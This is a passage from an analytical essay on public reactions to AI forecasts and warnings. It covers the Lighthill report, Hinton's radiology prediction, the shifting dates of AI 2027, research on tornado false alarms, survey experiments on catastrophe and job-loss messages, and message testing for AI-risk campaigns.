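Other researchers were making similar claims, however. In Britain, the Science Research Council, which funded much of the country's science, asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review AI. His report, published in 1973, quoted a forecast that human-level machine intelligence was possible in the 1980s, and said that discoveries in no part of the field had produced the "major impact that was then promised". He also argued that methods which succeeded on toy examples failed on real problems, because AI programs often worked by searching through possibilities, and the number of possibilities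 grew too quickly with the size of the problem.

Britain then cut its support for AI research to a few universities. This is the closest the early history comes to a documented false-alarm effect, because Lighthill, an official adviser, gave broken promises as a reason for his verdict. It is unclear how much that reason mattered, since his technical complaint was correct and would have been damaging by itself. American funding fell in the same decade, partly because Congress had told the Defense Department to pay only for research with a clear military use. Exaggerated claims about AI therefore only partly explain its first "winter", though they are usually given as the cause. Lighthill's readers were also deciding whether to fund more AI research, not whether to believe a warning about it.

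### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, because it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still train and employ radiologists. In 2025 Hinton said that he had spoken too broadly and had been wrong about the timing.

Medical students worried about AI. *Attitudes and perceptions of UK medical students towards artificial intelligence and radiology* surveyed 484 students at 19 British medical schools, and 49% said AI made them less likely to consider radiology. The figure was about 28% in *Attitudes and perceptions of Thai medical students regarding artificial intelligence in radiology*. A review of 21 such studies put the pooled figure at 22.4%, according to AuntMinnie's *Medical students concerned about AI's impact on radiology*.

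These percentages exaggerate the loss, because most of the students were never going to be radiologists. *Western Australian medical students' attitudes towards artificial intelligence in healthcare* reports that 22 of the 48 students who chose to explain their answers said they had no interest in radiology regardless of AI. A student who would never have applied can truthfully answer "less likely" without any hospital losing a radiologist.

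Students who had been interested in radiology are more informative. *Impact of artificial intelligence on the choice of radiology as a specialty* reports a survey of 101 students in São Paulo. Of the 26 who had considered radiology, 11 had dropped it because of AI. A Canadian survey in March 2018 had 322 responses, and AuntMinnie's *Are medical students avoiding radiology because of AI?* reported that one sixth of respondents had given up radiology as their first choice. That would be more than 50 people, but Radiology Business' *Rise of AI keeping some medical students away from radiology* gives the number as 14. The figures are consistent if the one sixth refers only to the students who would otherwise have put radiology first, about 84 of them. On that reading, AI had put off one sixth of likely radiologists, or about 4% of the whole sample.

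None of these surveys isolates the effect of Hinton's remark. Students were also reading about impressive AI results, and AuntMinnie's *Fear of AI may be scaring medical students from radiology* reports an American finding that what students heard from other doctors influenced them. The French evidence is weaker still. *Interventional radiology and artificial intelligence in radiology* links enthusiasm about AI to radiology's fall from first place among French trainees in 2012 to seventh in 2017, but Hinton spoke only near the end of that period.

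It is also unclear whether the worry faded as the predicted date approached. Murphy reports that one class took the same survey in 2017 and 2021, and the share who thought new technology would limit radiology jobs rose from 50% to 71%. RT Medical, a company that sells radiology software, describes a more recent survey of 401 Canadian students and residents. Only 2.5% called AI "extremely influential" in their choice, though another 57% reported a slight or moderate influence. The questions were different, so the two results don't establish a trend.

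A prediction like Hinton's can do damage long before anyone knows whether it is true, because a doctor who chose another specialty in 2018 cannot easily switch back in 2026. Damage to Hinton's reputation is harder to find. He won a Nobel Prize in 2024, and journalists still treat him as one of the most authoritative people warning about AI.

### *AI 2027* and its moving dates

*AI 2027* is a better test of what happens to forecasters now, because its authors have published their changes of mind as they went. Within weeks of the scenario's release in April 2025, almost a million people had visited its website and team members had spoken at Harvard and OpenAI, according to the AI Futures Project. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said the attention was at about the 90th percentile of his expectations. He said many readers learned from the scenario that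 AGI could come quickly, as the team had wanted. But he thinks the title made people focus on timing more than the team had anticipated, and some were annoyed to find that 2027 was not the team's median forecast.

Vice-President JD Vance said in an interview that he had read AI 2027. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* uses that interview to argue that people broadly took the scenario as a warning about competition with China rather than about unsafe AI. One politician's remarks can't establish how everyone read it, though Vance's interpretation matters more than most because of his power.

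By early 2026, AI progress was behind the schedule in the AI 2027 scenario. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best actual score was 74.5%. Other predictions were too low. OpenAI's annual revenue, for example, reached about $20 billion against a forecast of $18 billion.

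Kokotajlo and his co-authors had already moved their dates later. In January the Guardian reported that he had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom", and the Irish Examiner reprinted the story as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. Kokotajlo's own words, quoted in The Independent, were milder. He said that things were going "somewhat slower" than the scenario and that his guess was now around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty.

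These are his forecasts over a longer period. They are for different milestones, so the dates are only roughly comparable. An automated coder is AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers, and a superhuman AI researcher is the equivalent for AI research as a whole.

| When he forecast | Milestone | Date by which he gave it a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | AGI | About 2070 |
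| Early 2020 | AGI | About 2050 |
| December 2022 | AGI | 2027 |
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 |
| January 2026 | AGI | End of 2030 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | During 2027 |

The AI Futures Project published most of the earlier figures in reply to the January headlines. Between 2018 and 2022, Kokotajlo moved his predicted date more than forty years earlier, and hardly anyone outside the field noticed. Several newspapers reported it when he then delayed the date by two or three years. Readers who first heard of him from those articles would have thought he kept postponing his predicted apocalypse.

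The forecast dates soon moved earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its forecast for an automated coder about a year and a half earlier, and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* in August moved the forecasts slightly earlier still. METR then estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, calculated that this put AI's contribution to the pace of progress five months ahead of the original scenario. Even in their most aggressive model, such a pace had a less than 4% chance. The forecasters all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down, and they put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to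 65%.

People who concluded in January that events had refuted *AI 2027* were premature, and so were the US officials who took the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 as proof that AGI was far off. Declaring the scenario correct would be equally premature. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. He also complains that much of the supposedly new evidence was already known, since the companies had been describing their faster progress for months. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, gave readers of the military news site Defense One a simpler headline, that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year".

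The changes of date did not end Kokotajlo's access to policymakers, as he testified to the Senate in September. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026), published the day after the November update, suggests that disbelief has a source other than the changed dates. Wennerberg describes an audience at a book talk laughing when he asked about the people who worry about extinction. He thinks such people fail to persuade because they are too calm. In his view, anyone who really gave humanity a 10 to 50% chance of dying next year would be out of their mind with fear, whereas these researchers calmly make charts. This is one essayist's impression, but notably he hardly mentions the missed dates.

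### Forecasts that were too slow

Many AI predictions have been too early. Elon Musk, for example, forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which *2025 in AI predictions* marks as mostly false. AI has also beaten forecasts, sometimes by a wide margin, but lists of failed predictions usually leave those forecasts out.

In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems for school students. They expected about 13% by June 2022, but the actual score was 50%. Lifland has admitted that he "badly underestimated" progress on the same test. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Its superforecasters, who had excellent records on other questions, put the chance at 2.3%, and its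 AI experts put it at 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

The full list of predictions shows that AI forecasters are often wrong in both directions, but people who remember only the early predictions will conclude that forecasters exaggerate. The full list gives a fairer description, though a worse guide to policy. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* argues that forecasters shouldn't change their overall views much because they overshot on some tests that year. Forecasters who agree about test scores can also disagree about when transformative AI will arrive, since they differ over how much a test score means.

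### Tornadoes, hurricanes and icy roads

Most of the evidence on false alarms comes from research on weather warnings. About three quarters of American tornado warnings have been false alarms. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes across the United States from 1986 to 2004 and found that they killed more people in areas where earlier warnings had more often been false. An increase of one standard deviation in an area's false-alarm rate was associated with 12 to 29% more deaths, after controlling for factors such as the tornado's strength. Areas can differ in ways that a statistical model misses, but the effect is large.

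False alarms may make people less likely to act on warnings, but it is less clear that lost trust is the reason. Joseph Trainor and colleagues (2015) surveyed people about recent tornado warnings and found that those in counties with higher false-alarm rates were less likely to take shelter. But residents' beliefs about the false-alarm rate had little to do with the real one, so distrust based on the real rate is unlikely to explain the difference. Joseph Ripberger and colleagues (2015) did find a link with trust in another large survey. People who thought their warnings were inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less and were less inclined to act on the next warning, and their opinions partly reflected the actual record. Inaccuracy included failing to warn of real tornadoes, so forecasters can't protect trust simply by withholding warnings.

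Evidence from hurricane evacuations is somewhat reassuring. After two storms threatened the Carolinas in 1996, Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter asked coastal residents how they had decided whether to leave. The false alarm from the first storm had little influence on whether people evacuated for the second.

Laboratory experiments can vary false alarms directly. In the 1970s and 1980s, the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz warned volunteers of an electric shock, cancelled it, and warned them again. The volunteers showed fewer physical signs of fear the second time. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) had people decide, night after night, whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost money, but leaving the roads untreated on a freezing night cost much more. A computer advised them, giving some groups more false alarms than others. Both very high and very low false-alarm rates led to worse decisions,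 while a slight reduction in the rate made no significant difference. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved people's decisions and made them more willing to follow the advice.

The false-alarm effect should be weaker for warnings about superintelligence, because a forecast of AGI takes years to check, and by then many listeners will have forgotten who made it. Breznitz's volunteers found out within minutes that the shock was not coming, and a resident of Oklahoma learns within the hour whether a tornado struck. But tornado warnings come from one agency with a public record, while AI forecasts come from company executives, campaigners and researchers whom the public may not tell apart. Musk's missed date could therefore make people trust Kokotajlo somewhat less.

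The bigger difference is that a weather service is sometimes proved right. An existential catastrophe would happen only once, so the people warning about it can't win back trust by pointing to a previous one. They would have to do it by getting smaller predictions right, such as how quickly AI will improve or what kinds of accident it will cause. Focus groups have found that a real incident can win back some trust.

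### How much trust a miss should cost

An example with invented numbers shows how failed and successful predictions should change a listener's trust in a source. Suppose the listener gives the source a 50% chance of being reliable. A reliable source's predictions fail 30% of the time, and an unreliable source's fail 90% of the time.

Suppose a listener thinks a source has a 50% chance of being reliable, and the source's prediction turns out wrong. Out of 100 such sources, 15 of the 50 reliable ones and 45 of the 50 unreliable ones would have been wrong. Since 15 of those 60 are reliable, the listener's trust falls to 25%. A second wrong prediction lowers it to 10%.

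The source then makes a correct prediction. Out of 100 sources that the listener trusts this little, 10 are reliable and 7 of them would have been right, while 90 are unreliable and 9 of them would have been right. The chance that the source is reliable is now 7 in 16, or about 44%. One success almost reverses the effect of two failures because unreliable sources are so rarely right.

In this example, a miss cuts the odds that the source is reliable to a third of their previous value, and a hit multiplies them by seven. These factors would be different for other predictions. If the prediction was that AI would improve next year, for instance, a hit should barely change anyone's trust in the source. The calculation also treats each prediction as a separate test, but five predictions based on the same mistaken assumption should count as one mistake.

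The listener above heard unqualified predictions. Most careful forecasters give probabilities, so a missed date should reduce trust in them much less. Suppose a listener starts with equal trust in two forecasters, one who gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by a certain year and a sceptic who gives it 2%. If the year passes without AGI, the listener's trust in the first forecaster should fall only from 50% to about 45%, because the first had given that outcome 80% and the sceptic had given it 98%. If AGI had arrived, trust in the first should have risen to about 91%.

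Forecasters who give probabilities can still lose trust. If a forecaster gives a 20% chance to each of ten unrelated events and none of them happens, trust should fall to about 12%. To be judged fairly, forecasters also need to say clearly what would count as a correct prediction. Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 was rather vague, so Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* made it specific and gave that version about a 6% chance. It also said Anthropic deserved some credit for making a prediction at all.

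Ordinary listeners won't do these calculations, and many never hear the probability. Someone who knows only the title *AI 2027* has heard a prediction with no probability attached, and will probably count it as wrong if 2027 ends without AGI.

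## Experiments on warnings of catastrophe and on near dates

In an experiment, researchers randomly choose who hears a claim, then ask everyone the same questions. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the claim caused the difference. The effects of real warnings can seldom be isolated this clearly, because the warnings tend to come when AI has just improved. Two sets of experiments are closely relevant to imminence claims, though each tested only one part of such a claim. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed people warnings of catastrophe but never varied the date. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang did vary the date, but their forecast was about jobs rather than catastrophe.

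### Headlines about catastrophe

Hoes and Gilardi tested the distraction hypothesis on ordinary people in three experiments in 2024, with 3,000 people in February, 3,000 in May and 4,800 in June. All were American except half of the May group, who were British.

The researchers divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity, another read five about AI's current harms, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

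Participants in February then rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" various problems. Hoes and Gilardi came to think that this question mixed up how probable a harm is with how bad it would be, so in May they asked separately about likelihood (within the next ten years) and impact. In June they asked about capability, likelihood and impact.

In June, respondents already took current harms more seriously than catastrophe. They thought AI was more capable of causing current harms, and that these harms were more likely to happen. They rated the impact of current harms and catastrophe about equally, which is odd if they took the question literally, since a threat to humanity would be far worse than a biased hiring tool. A ten-point scale may be too short to register the difference.

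These are the effects of reading the catastrophe headlines:

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause current harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
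| AI's capability to cause current harms | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause current harms | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of current harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of current harms | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of current harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of current harms | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines did nothing. Researchers usually take a value below 0.05 seriously. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so three or four would fall below 0.05 by luck even if no headline had any effect (69 × 0.05 is about 3.5). The adjusted p-values allow for this.

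The catastrophe headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. This result was robust on the five-point scale but less so on the ten-point one. In February, the same headlines also made people think AI was more capable of causing current harms, which is the opposite of distracting them from those harms. The June effects were too small to distinguish from chance.

In May, the perceived impact of current harms fell by 0.42 points. This was the largest effect in the table, it was in the direction the critics predicted, and it missed the usual threshold for significance by only 0.001. The fall did not recur in June, and the June experiment deserves more weight because it was larger and its participants rated every statement about current harms, whereas those in May rated one picked at random. June's unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a plausible range for the effect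 from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, which leaves little room for a fall as large as May's. It may be that only the British participants reacted this way. But if the Americans in May behaved like the Americans in June, the British ratings would have had to fall by nearly a whole point, which seems like a large effect for five headlines to produce.

Even if the fall was real, distraction might not explain it. Someone who has just read about the end of humanity may rate the impact of misinformation 7 instead of 8 because they are now comparing the two, while caring about misinformation as much as before.

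The paper's title is a little too strong. The table supports the more careful claim in the text, that there is no *consistent* evidence of distraction.

The experiments also leave out much of what critics worry about. Participants read the headlines once, in a survey, and answered straight away. They rated their concern but did not have to give up any time or money. They could give every harm a 10, whereas the distraction hypothesis is about what happens when people can't attend to everything. Hoes and Gilardi also collected some rankings and asked people about a petition for responsible AI development, but they based their answer on the ratings. A harder test would give each participant $10 to divide between a charity working on extinction risk and one working on, say, wrongful arrests.

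The control group saw no headlines, so the headlines about extinction also did not take the place of any others, whereas in a newspaper they might. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI as human, accepts that the results are evidence against distraction in individuals, but says they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

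Reading five headlines is also much weaker exposure than hearing a full talk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey of people at the Harvard talk. Among the 89 who answered questions both before and after it, the median estimate of the existential risk from AI rose from 50% to 70%. The median exaggerates the change because respondents chose between ranges 20 points wide; the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. They also agreed more strongly afterwards that the risk should be a global priority. But these people had chosen to attend a talk on superintelligence and were very worried before it began. There was no control group, and an audience may shift its answers partly out of politeness to the speaker. The survey suggests only that a long argument can change the views of people who are already interested.

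### The same forecast with three dates

In March 2024 Menon and Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults. They told three groups that experts predicted advances in machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. Each group heard a different date for the arrival of this "transformative AI": 2026, 2030 or 2060. A control group got no forecast. Everyone then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, said how worried they were, and gave their opinion of several policies.

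*Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, published in The Journal of Politics, found that the date in an AI forecast made very little difference. According to the abstract given by UC Merced (2025), shorter timelines generally did not increase worry about losing jobs, or support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money to retrain workers. Taken together, the three groups that read a forecast were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but no more supportive of any of the policies.

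UC Merced's longer account, *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), says near the top that shorter timelines made people "slightly more anxious" about losing their jobs, but further down it says that only the 2060 date significantly raised worry. These can't both be the main result, and the abstract supports the second. The "slightly more anxious" line probably describes the effect of reading any forecast, which was real but didn't depend on the date being near.

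Zhang may not have been very surprised. The publications on her website's *Research* page include a 2022 paper called "No Rage Against the Machines: Threat of Automation Does Not Change Policy Preferences".

Naming 2026 instead of 2060 did not have a large effect on people's worry, but it could have had a small one. If the four groups were about the same size, each had roughly 610 people. A comparison between two groups of that size will usually detect an effect of 0.16 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people's answers typically vary), but will often miss a smaller one. A small effect might still matter for a message that reaches tens of millions of people.

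A more serious limitation is that participants seem largely not to have believed the dates they were given. According to UC Merced, their views of when job losses would come hardly changed, though those who had read about rapid progress did guess somewhat earlier. The experiment is therefore good evidence of how people react when experts announce that AI will soon take their jobs, which is mostly with indifference, but much weaker evidence of how they would behave if they were convinced.

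### Why 2060 might have worried people more

Menon and Zhang suggest that a forecast of 2060 raised worry because it seemed more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. This is plausible, because a reader in March 2024 could look around a full office and doubt that machines would replace the people in it within two years.

But in a 2023 survey of American adults, reported in *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), the median forecast was that AGI would arrive in two years, and 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. If half the public already expected AGI by 2025, a forecast of 2026 should not have sounded absurd. The two findings may be compatible, since someone who thinks of AGI as a better ChatGPT could expect it next year and still not expect it to replace nurses. At least one other survey found that the public expected AGI to be more than twenty years away, so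 the answers evidently depend a lot on what people think they are being asked.

The paper acknowledges that the study did not test how credible people found the experts' forecasts. Asking each participant how believable the forecasts were would have helped settle this.

The 2060 forecast's apparently larger effect might also be due to chance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the 2060 forecast raised worry by 0.13 standard deviations and the 2030 forecast raised it by 0.09. With groups of this size, only the first effect would be statistically significant, yet the difference between the two could easily be due to chance. To show that a distant date worries people more, researchers have to compare the 2060 group with the 2026 group directly. It isn't enough that only the 2060 group differs from the control group. The safest reading is that near dates did not help.

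The experiment also happens to offer a way to study the effect of false alarms. In 2024, about 600 randomly chosen Americans were told that AI capable of replacing workers across the professions would arrive in 2026, and similar people were told it would arrive in 2060. If researchers could find them again in 2027, they could ask whether they trust AI experts less. Most would have forgotten the forecast, which would also be a useful finding.

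### Construal level theory

Menon and Zhang drew on construal level theory, which holds that people think about distant things abstractly and about close things concretely. For example, people think of a wedding a year away as a celebration of love, but the day before, they think about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel. The theory applies the same idea to distance in space, to people unlike oneself and to events that seem unlikely, and treats all of these as forms of "psychological distance". If it is right, people should think of their own payslip and mortgage when they are told that AI will arrive in two years, but only of a vague social trend when the date is 2060. The nearer date should therefore worry them more and make them more likely to want something done.

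Recent evidence has weakened the case for the theory. In *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025) repeated one of the theory's founding experiments, from 1998, with nearly 3,000 people. Participants think about activities in the near or the distant future, then choose between a concrete and an abstract description of each. Locking a door, for example, could be "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house". In the original experiment, the distant-future group scored 0.92 standard deviations higher on abstraction, which would put its average member above about 82% of the near-future group. In the repeat, the difference was 0.08, which would put that person above about 53%.

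That was part of a project in which 78 laboratories tested 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. The effect of spatial distance was 0.04 standard deviations, compared with 0.55 originally, and the effect of likelihood was 0.03. The effect of social distance was the opposite of what the theory predicts, but fell to almost exactly zero once the researchers corrected for a flaw in the questionnaire. A separate team repeated 20 randomly chosen published studies of the theory with samples two and a half times as large, and 19 failed to replicate, according to SIPS's *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a conference abstract. Calderon and colleagues also cite a reanalysis of the older literature, which found far more positive results than studies of that size should produce, presumably because journals favored successful studies.

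Near dates could still affect people, since the 78 laboratories tested whether distance changes how abstractly people think, not what they then do. But the replications have greatly weakened the main theoretical reason to expect an effect, so Menon and Zhang's result seems less in need of an explanation specific to AI.

The theory would not have given a clear prediction about imminence claims anyway, because it treats improbability as a form of distance, as it does time. A forecast of mass job losses by 2026 is close in time but seems unlikely to a sceptical reader. The same forecast for 2060 is distant in time but seems more likely. A supporter of the theory could explain either result, which is a weakness of the theory.

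Some methods may work better than dates at making a risk feel close. For *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that helps people write a story about their own lives under some future policy. Participants fill in a form about their circumstances, the system writes an opening, and they continue the story with its suggestions. In the story for one experiment, with 1,007 people, the participant needs a specialist, but the next appointment is 14 months away because the government has cut grants for training doctors. In the story for another, with 894 people, a cyberattack on satellites disrupts daily life.

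Co-writing made the risk feel closer than reading an expert's story on the same subject did, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. It also raised support for protecting satellites by 0.54 standard deviations, but support for science funding by only 0.16. Compared with using the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity, the gain in support for science funding was 0.10 and could be due to chance. The researchers increased the number of policy questions from two to seven between the experiments, which could explain part of the difference in support between the two topics.

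Ashkinaze and colleagues showed that people can come to feel a danger is close to them without changing their minds about policy, but the study was not about AI risk, so it is only suggestive here. In the science funding experiment, almost all the change in attitudes came from people who had known little about the subject. If that applies to AI, making the danger vivid should have worked better in 2023 than it will on people who have now been hearing about AI for four years.

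### Job forecasts and demand for policy

Other researchers have tested forecasts about automation without varying the date. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. They invented three statements by a politician. The pessimistic statement said that automation and AI would destroy jobs and worsen working conditions, and promised to protect workers. The optimistic one said that automation and AI would create jobs and raise productivity, and promised to promote these technologies. The balanced one combined the two. A control group read no statement.

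Even in the control group, which read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The pessimistic statement also made people 12.1 points more likely to mention job losses when explaining their answer.

This seems to contradict Menon and Zhang, who found no effect on policy views. Some of the difference is probably due to Battiston and colleagues' sample, which was more than four times as large. Their statements were also stronger treatments because they combined a forecast with a politician's promise, and people may have been agreeing with the promise. But the results differ mostly because the two teams asked different questions. Battiston and colleagues got their clear result by asking whether politicians should intervene, yes or no. When they asked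 about particular policies, such as redistribution, support rose slightly after *any* statement, including the optimistic one, so the warning itself seems to have added little. A forecast of job losses can apparently persuade people that politicians should intervene without persuading them to support any particular policy.

Battiston and colleagues then offered participants a choice of petitions on Change.org. The optimistic and balanced statements each made people about 3 points less willing to sign one. The researchers conclude that "politicizing" AI reduces mobilisation, but this does not apply to warnings, since the pessimistic statement had no significant effect.

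The petitions are more useful for showing how few people act on the support they state. Almost 43% of participants said they intended to sign, but only around 3% did, although signing took just a click on a link at the end of the survey and a visit to another website. The researchers could not trace signatures back to the statements people had read, so neither these experiments on AI and jobs nor Hoes and Gilardi's ratings can show how many people a warning would persuade to sign.

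The effects on opinion were also no longer detectable about two months later, when the team questioned 2,991 of the participants again. A follow-up of that size would very probably have detected the original effects at full strength, but it might well have missed them at half strength. A great deal had happened in between, including Donald Trump's election and the collapse of the German government.

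The effect of research findings on people's views may last longer than that of a politician's speech. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2022), in *The End of Work Feels Near*, surveyed 5,147 working or job-seeking adults in the United States and Germany. More than half expected digital technology to raise unemployment. The researchers told one group of participants about a study of several countries that found robots had caused no net loss of jobs. This reduced worry about unemployment by 0.15 standard deviations, and the effect persisted in a follow-up survey. They told another group that the same study found robots had reduced the share of work done by low-skilled people. This had very little effect, as about 90% of participants already expected automation to hurt some workers more than others.

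Here a message worked when it told people something they did not already believe. Warnings about AI and jobs may now have so little effect partly because most people already think AI will destroy jobs. In the 2024 survey by Battiston and colleagues, 66% did.

The reassurance's effect on what people wanted from government depended on their views of technology. Optimists became less interested in intervention, people with neutral views became somewhat more interested, and pessimists didn't change their policy preferences, although they were the ones whose fear of unemployment fell. Whether a message raises or lowers worry is therefore a poor guide to which policies people will support.

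Showing people what AI can do may work better than forecasting what it will do. Battiston and colleagues describe an experiment in which Massimo Anelli and others showed workers videos of a language model doing the most common core task in their own occupation. The videos affected support for taxing automation and regulating AI, but not for ordinary redistribution. Like the story-writing system, they showed viewers something recognisable from their own lives instead of a general trend, and unlike a predicted date, they also gave viewers evidence.

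### How the designs compare

| Experiment | Fieldwork | What people read | Effect on concern | Effect on policy views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | February to June 2024 | Headlines about catastrophe | AI seemed more capable of catastrophe; no consistent change for current harms | Not among the main results |
| Menon and Zhang | March 2024 | Job forecast dated 2026, 2030 or 2060 | Rose after any forecast, but no more for nearer dates | None |
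| Battiston and colleagues | October to November 2024 | A politician's pessimistic statement | Mentions of job losses up 12.1 points | Demand for intervention up 6.7 points, gone about two months later |
| Arntz and colleagues | February to March 2019 | Research finding no net job losses | Worry about unemployment down 0.15 standard deviations | Depended on people's earlier views |

Only one row concerns catastrophe and only one varies the date, so the experiments don't directly test a statement like Hubinger's, which puts a chance of extinction within a decade. The two results also can't safely be combined to show that such warnings raise concern about catastrophe without changing concern about current harms, whatever the date, because the date may matter more for death than for job loss. A forty-year-old might not care much whether AI takes her job in 2030 or 2060, if she thinks she could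 retrain or expects to have retired, but she might care a great deal whether it kills her children in 2030 or 2060.

The fieldwork is also old. Menon and Zhang finished theirs in March 2024 and Hoes and Gilardi in June 2024, before AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and solved problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. Participants who doubted that AI could replace a software engineer by 2026 were judging from the chatbots of early 2024. People recruited today have seen much more capable AI, and many have already come across a warning like Coxon's.

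This gives a way to test the credibility explanation. If near dates had little effect in 2024 because people found them hard to believe, a forecast for 2030 should raise worry more now than it did then. If people simply don't respond much to dates, it should have as little effect as before. Researchers could test this by repeating Menon and Zhang's experiment with new forecast years and adding versions that forecast a catastrophe. The new experiment would need to be larger, since detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations with reasonable confidence takes about 1,600 people for each version of the message, and detecting one of 0.05 takes about 6,300.

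## Message tests: which speakers and evidence people find plausible

Many campaigners who want to warn the public about AI use message tests to decide which dangers to mention, whom to quote and what evidence to give. In these tests, people read or hear several messages and say which they find most convincing. In one kind, the dial test, participants turn a hand-held dial or move an on-screen slider as they listen to a script, up when they like what they hear and down when they don't. Engagious, a company that sells dial tests, argues that it is better to record reactions in the moment because people remember them badly. *Do touch that dial* (Lawson et al., 2020) adds that the method can identify the moment in a message that changes how people feel.

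### What people like and what persuades them

A message test records people's opinion of a message, whereas a randomised experiment measures the message's effect on their other opinions. Someone can rate an advert against drink-driving as very powerful and still drive after drinking. Across 151 pairs of messages with both kinds of evidence, the message people rated higher was the more effective one only 58% of the time, which is not significantly better than chance.

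In pre-tests for the COVID-19 paper *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors*, for example, participants rated several messages as more persuasive than a control message. The researchers then tested four messages in randomised studies. All four made people more willing to follow public health advice than no message did, but none consistently did better than a standard message.

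Message tests are useful for finding out which claims an audience rejects and why, but they predict poorly how many people a message would persuade. The people who run them also often want a particular result, or work for clients who do.

### Jobs and children ahead of extinction

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They work for the campaign agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations, and the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk. The paper lists no funder.

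The test used three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time. The aim was to find messages that would lead people to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

Of the six message themes, jobs scored highest, children also did very well, and weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Existential risk came last overall. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups but ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24, so the results don't quite support the abstract's claim that it did worst "across all demographics".

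This method forces people to choose, so they can't give every message ten out of ten. But it can only rank messages. Suppose a message about jobs would get 12 people in 100 to sign a petition and one about extinction would get 10. If most people found the jobs message slightly better, the extinction message would come last despite working nearly as well. A ranking also shows little about how strongly people feel, and a campaign may gain more from a few people who are frightened enough to volunteer than from many who mildly agree.

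Each theme had only three messages, so a single message could shift its average score. Mental health did badly largely because of one line, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Without that line, the theme's average was about zero, because people picked its messages as best and worst about equally often. Inequality did badly too. Yet the Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* reports American voters' views on statements from well-known people, and one of the two with the highest net agreement was an accusation that AI is helping to "install a rich and powerful elite". That message is also about inequality, so wording evidently matters a good deal.

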